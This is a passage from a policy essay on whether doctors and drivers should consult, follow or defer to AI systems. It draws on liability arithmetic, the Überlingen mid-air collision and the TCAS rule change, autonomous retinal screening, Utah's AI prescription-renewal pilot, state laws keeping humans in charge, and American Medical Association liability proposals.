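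In medicine, Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla are the best-known advocates of letting AI work alone, while Amelie Berz defends a conditional duty to use and follow it. Froomkin and colleagues predict such a duty but worry about its consequences. The duty to consult has spread furthest. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that 81 percent of American doctors use AI in their work, up from 38 percent in 2023. But the average doctor has only 2.3 uses for it, and 70 percent see it as a way to automate tasks that contribute to burnout. A doctor whose software drafts notes isn't consulting it about a diagnosis, and doctors who use AI don't necessarily blame colleagues who don't. Medicine therefore seems not to have reached the tipping point even for consulting.

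### From consulting to stepping aside

Human final authority could disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. A plausible route has six steps, none of which looks drastic when it happens:

| Step | Status in medicine |
|---|---|
| A guideline recommends an AI tool | Beginning |
| Using the tool becomes custom | Beginning |
| Doctors have to document overrides | Observed with older software, proposed for AI |
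| Hospitals or insurers penalise overrides | Observed in isolated cases |
| Doctors stop overriding | Predicted |
| The human role looks like a removable cost | Predicted for most tasks |

Guideline writers have been cautious so far. The American Diabetes Association accepts AI screening for diabetic eye disease as an alternative to conventional screening, so doctors may use it but don't have to. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against AI that highlights polyps during colonoscopy, and a panel writing in the BMJ made a weak recommendation against routine use. Although the AI finds more polyps, the BMJ panel expected it to prevent few cancers and to send many more people for repeat examinations.

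If a guideline recommended an AI tool, courts could use the guideline as evidence of competent practice, and doctors who refused to use the tool would have fewer colleagues to testify for them. Doctors might then start using the tool to avoid lawsuits, which would strengthen the custom of using it.

A hospital that has paid for a tool wants to know why doctors reject its advice, so it next requires them to record their reasons. Many prescribing systems already make doctors give a reason for overriding a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs, yet doctors still often override warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so doctors learned to click past them. Having to give reasons would put more pressure on doctors if the system were usually right, especially if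 they had to give reasons only when they disagreed with it.

Penalties for overriding AI have already appeared in a few places. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported on an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California whose software flagged a patient for sepsis. The nurse thought the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood counts. But overriding it required a doctor's approval, and the nurse expected to be disciplined if the override turned out to be a mistake, so the nurse drew blood for the test. The procedure was minor, but the nurse had the kind of specialist knowledge that makes an override likely to be right.

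That November, STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm had predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. The company said the tool was only a guide and did not decide coverage. If STAT is right, an employer can enforce a duty to follow software for financial reasons, whether or not anyone has shown the software is more accurate. Malpractice insurers, by contrast, have shown little interest in punishing overrides.

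There is no sign yet that doctors in general have stopped overriding AI advice. In the trials with GPT-5 and in the Kenyan clinics, they often ignored good advice. But those doctors faced no penalty for disagreeing, so the trials can't show what doctors would do if an employer or a court held disagreement against them.

Finally, a hospital might stop paying for human review. It would judge the review by how many errors the reviewers catch, and doctors who have stopped overriding the AI because it is risky would catch none. The radiologist's check, worth $20 a scan in the earlier example, would now be worth nothing and still cost $50. The hospital would conclude that the radiologist had nothing to contribute, although the penalties for overriding might be why the radiologist caught no errors. Lack of practice would make this worse, and 88 percent of the doctors in the survey that Pennic reports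 were worried about losing skills.

### When overriding is the riskier choice

Doctors don't have to believe in a duty to follow AI to behave as if they had one. Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about which of two drugs a patient needs, and the wrong drug will cause a $400,000 injury. The doctor thinks there is a 60 percent chance that their own choice is right. If they override the AI and are wrong, a patient has a 30 percent chance of suing and winning. If they follow the AI and it is wrong, the chance is only 10 percent, because the doctor can point to the system's record. (All the figures are invented.)

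| Choice | Chance of injury | Chance of paying if injured | Expected damages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Override the AI | 40% | 30% | $48,000 |
| Follow the AI | 60% | 10% | $24,000 |

Following the AI halves the expected damages but makes an injury one and a half times as likely. It would injure 20 more people for every 100 such patients.

Let O be the chance of paying after wrongly overriding the AI and F the chance of paying after wrongly following it. Overriding carries less legal risk only if the doctor's confidence that the AI is wrong is above O / (O + F), which here is 30 / 40, or 75 percent. A doctor who is between 50 and 75 percent sure has to choose between overriding, which is better for the patient, and following the AI, which is legally safer for the doctor.

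Insurance pays most damages, so the legal pressure to follow AI is weaker than the dollar figures suggest, though a lawsuit still takes up a doctor's time, disturbs their sleep and harms their reputation. The pressure can also help patients. When doctors kept their own answers against the dermatology system CORA and either the doctor or CORA was right, the doctor was right only about a third of the time. If a doctor who feels 60 percent sure is right in 35 percent of such cases, a legal rule that discourages overriding prevents injuries. But the rule also discourages the nurse who knows about the leukaemia from overriding the AI.

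### The Überlingen collision

Aviation has already resolved a conflict between human and machine instructions in the machine's favor. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects other aircraft by radio and, if two are about to collide, directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS follows programmed rules and is not AI in the modern sense, but it raised the same question of whether to obey a person or a machine.

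On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a DHL cargo plane with two pilots were flying at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while technicians worked on the radar and telephone systems. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the cargo plane to descend.

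The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the crew kept following the controller. The cargo pilots followed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided 36 seconds after TCAS issued its instructions, killing all 71 people on board. The controller hadn't known what instructions TCAS had given either crew.

German investigators partly blamed the rules. International documents on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the more important safeguard. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after a similar conflict in January 2001, injuring about 100 people. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, changed its procedures. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.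 Controllers must stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports responding to TCAS.

This is the clearest form of a duty to follow, and it took one fatal accident to settle an argument that had been open for years. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that wars and other shocks could discredit an old norm and make people look for a new one. A well-publicised death after a doctor overrode an AI might discredit human final authority in the same way, though a death after a doctor obeyed one could strengthen support for it.

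But the case for obeying TCAS depends on a kind of coordination that most medical decisions lack. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so each instruction is safe on the assumption that the other crew will follow theirs. The controller's plan might also have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. When a radiologist overrides an AI, nobody else is relying on the radiologist to agree with it.

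The pilots also had well under a minute to act, and the controller's information was older than the machine's because radar updates only every few seconds. A doctor usually has time to order another test or ask a colleague. The closest medical equivalent is probably the automated defibrillator, which analyses the patient's heart rhythm and normally delivers a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. A bystander can't overrule it, and people have accepted this for decades because the decision is urgent and narrow and the bystander has less information than the machine.

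The precedent fits driverless cars better. If most cars on a road coordinated with each other, one person who braked or swerved unexpectedly could disrupt that coordination for everyone. Today's driverless cars already have to cope with unpredictable human drivers, so this argument would apply only if driverless cars became far more common.

The TCAS rule also didn't lead to automation replacing pilots. Airbus later built an autopilot that can fly the avoidance manoeuvre, but pilots can still disconnect it. More than two decades after the rule changed, airlines still have two pilots in the cockpit. Regulators can require people to follow a machine in one kind of emergency without removing them from the rest of the job.

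### Medical systems that already act alone

In a few areas of medicine, AI already makes decisions that no clinician reviews. The Food and Drug Administration authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It checks the retinas of people with diabetes for damage that needs an eye specialist's attention. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the retinas, and the software decides whether to refer the patient or repeat the test in a year. In its main trial, among the 819 patients whose results the researchers could analyse, it identified 87 percent of those with such damage and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it.

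The system, now called LumineticsCore, is still on the market and has competitors. Medicare pays for the test, but use has been modest. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for this kind of screening up to June 2023 in the United States, which has more than 30 million diabetics.

Retinal screening skipped the six-step route. Primary care doctors don't normally read retinal photographs, and many of their patients never see an eye specialist, so the software makes a decision that often nobody made before. A specialist still examines everyone the software refers and chooses the treatment. Humans lack final authority only over the patients the software clears, who include the one in eight people with the disease whom it misses.

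Utah's prescription pilot is more of a challenge to doctors, because it takes over something they already do. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The AI asks the patient about their condition, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The programme excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI could handle that class alone. The company also took out malpractice insurance for the system.

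Utah allowed this through a programme that relaxes rules for companies testing AI, so it is an experiment in one state, not a general licence for AI to prescribe. A doctor also chose each drug originally. But renewing a prescription means deciding that nothing important has changed, and that decision is sometimes wrong. Supporters elsewhere want to go further. AMA (2026), a resolution before the American Medical Association, the country's biggest doctors' organisation, cites a model bill on AI medical services from the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank that drafts laws for states.

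Neither system obliges patients or doctors to use AI. But after a few years of use, someone arguing that humans should defer to AI could cite results from real patients instead of relying on simulations, as they had to before these systems existed.

### Laws that keep a human in charge

A professional can't be negligent for failing to do something illegal, so a ban on using AI removes any legal duty to use it. The ban may strengthen the moral duty, since advocates can then accuse the government of causing deaths.

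The most important bans on driverless cars are in the north-east of the United States. According to Axios, the doctors' letter identifies efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. New York law has long required drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City in January 2026, but withdrew the plan the next month for lack of support in the legislature. In Boston, city councillors proposed in 2025 requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle.

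Many supporters of these measures want to protect drivers' jobs. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters union strongly backed both bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. People worried about jobs will still be worried if crash statistics improve, so their resistance could outlast the dispute about safety. It also depends more on politics than on any principle about who should decide, and a deal to compensate drivers might end it.

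Some laws reserve particular medical decisions for humans. The AMA's *AI state advocacy and policy priorities* (2024) describes a California law, SB 1120, that allows only a doctor or another competent health professional to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity when an insurer reviews a claim. Bills in Oklahoma and New York would have let insurers' AI approve claims but required a doctor to review refusals. Such rules give humans final authority over refusals but not approvals, which protects patients from the mistake they fear most, a wrongful refusal.

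Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000, though therapists may still use it for administrative work. A therapist there therefore couldn't have a legal duty to hand over treatment to AI, even if a trial showed that patients did better with it.

Medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, may provide a more flexible defence. The same AMA brief quotes an April 2024 report by the federation that represents state boards, which called "failure to apply human judgement to any output of AI" a breach of professional duty. This guidance is not law, and each board decides how to apply it. If boards enforced it, a doctor who obeyed the AI to avoid a lawsuit could be disciplined for failing to use their own judgement. A bill in Georgia would have let the state's board discipline doctors who failed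 to review AI decisions, but it never reached a floor vote.

Federal policy is moving against some of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. An order can't repeal a state law, and states have traditionally regulated medical practice and driving licences. But Congress could override state bans with a federal law on autonomous vehicles, and the driverless car industry has been lobbying for national rules.

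### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA) is an influential defender of human final authority in American medicine. It supports legislation requiring AI tools to be used "at the direction of the treating physician" (Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). In November 2026, it adopted the position that AI can't be licensed as a physician (AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*).

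Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that under the AMA's October 2026 framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. Supporters of a duty to defer to better AI hold a similar view. Because the framework allows AI to earn authority, someone will eventually argue that a system has done so.

In its October issue brief on liability, the AMA proposes dividing responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA thinks it unfair to make doctors the safeguard against harm from AI when they have little control over how companies develop it and hospitals use it, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. It also criticises indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer cover the vendor's legal costs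 (Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

In November the AMA called for state and federal legislation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes its main demands:

- Doctors should be protected from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors that result when they require the use of a particular product.
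- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

These demands protect a doctor who follows the AI. If the AI recommends the wrong drug because a laboratory result was missing, and the doctor had no way to know, the patient would have a claim against the company or perhaps the hospital, which seems fair. But if the AI recommends the right drug and the doctor overrides it, the product hasn't injured anyone, so the protection doesn't apply. A lawyer could argue that a tool designed to advise doctors is being used "as intended" when a doctor rejects its advice, but the injury would still come from the doctor's decision.

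An older AMA position, set out in a 2024 brief, protects doctors who don't use AI. The AMA opposed penalizing them while regulation, validation and the standard of care were still unsettled. It also wanted to prohibit hospitals, insurers and governments from making AI use a condition of licensure, participation, payment or coverage. These positions oppose even a duty to consult AI, but the protection from penalties is temporary by its own terms. It would lapse for any tool whose value had become clear, which is when a duty to use the tool would be most likely to arise.

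So a doctor who never asks the AI has some protection and a doctor who follows it would get more, but one who asks and disagrees would get none from either proposal. The formula for the doctor choosing between two drugs shows the effect, again with invented figures:

| Legal rule | Chance of paying after a wrong override | Chance of paying after wrongly following | Confidence at which overriding becomes safer |
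|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The original example | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Protection only for following | 30% | 0% | Never |
| Equal treatment | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Protection for overrides unless grossly negligent | 5% | 10% | 33% |

Under the second rule, a doctor who was 99 percent sure that the AI was wrong would still take on some legal risk by overriding it. The protection for following the AI wouldn't be absolute, because following advice the doctor knows is wrong is hard to describe as proper use. But when a doctor has only ordinary doubts, the AMA's proposal would make deferring legally safer, which would weaken the authority that the AMA's other policies defend.

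The fourth rule, the exception that Froomkin and colleagues considered, goes too far in the other direction because a doctor could lower their legal risk by overriding an AI that was probably right. Equal treatment comes closest to what patients need when the two mistakes would do equal harm.

One part of the November policy does help human final authority. If a hospital has to pay for errors caused by AI that it requires doctors to use, it has a reason to let them decide whether to use it. Developers also have a reason to keep doctors in charge. In an Alabama wrongful death case that Bettelheim mentions, the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. As long as courts accept such terms, companies will want doctors to have formal final authority, even if doctors have little time to exercise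 it.

### When the duty would stop at consulting

If doctors' disagreements with AI tended to help patients, the duty to use AI in medicine could be limited to consulting it. Whether they help varies by task, so hospitals would have to record each override and what happened to the patient afterwards. They would also need to record cases in which the doctor had doubts but followed the AI anyway. Otherwise the records would include harm from overrides but not harm from doubts that doctors didn't act on. If the records showed that overrides helped, a hospital would have no good reason to discourage them.

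Courts would have to apply the same standard to doctors who followed the AI and doctors who overrode it. Either way, the doctor would have to show only that they had considered whether the AI's recommendation fitted the patient. Berz's requirement of a clinical reason for departing from a reliable tool isn't quite equal treatment, because it places a greater burden on the doctor who disagrees. It could still be tolerable if courts accepted reasons such as an unusual history or a bedside finding, and didn't treat a bad outcome as proof that the reason was bad.

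Employers matter at least as much as courts, since a doctor may meet a manager every week but never face a jury. A hospital that ranks doctors by how often they agree with the software creates a duty to follow it, whatever the hospital's written policy. The hospital could instead review the quality of doctors' decisions to override the software, and let staff act on relevant knowledge without fear of discipline.

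Somebody also has to pay for the doctor's time. Independent human judgments mostly benefit future patients and other hospitals, so an individual hospital will pay for too few of them. A legislature or public health service could fund the review or require it, at least for a sample of cases.

These conditions won't hold everywhere. Consulting is too slow when a decision must be made in seconds, and too unpredictable when safety depends on everyone following the same instructions. A duty to follow is easier to defend in those cases. If good records showed that overrides harmed patients even when doctors had training, feedback and no fear of being sued, equal treatment in court wouldn't be enough to preserve doctors' final authority over that task. Supporters of that authority would have to argue that accountability or human control was worth the extra injuries.

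A compromise is harder in driving, because a person can't consult a driverless car and then decide how to steer. The closest equivalent to a duty to consult is a requirement for driver assistance. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include a system that detects the speed limit and warns or slows a driver who exceeds it. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator, and can switch it off for the journey. If assistance made human drivers nearly as safe as driverless cars, the duty could be limited to using it. The comparison of Waymo with newer human-driven cars suggests that today's safety features fall far short of that.
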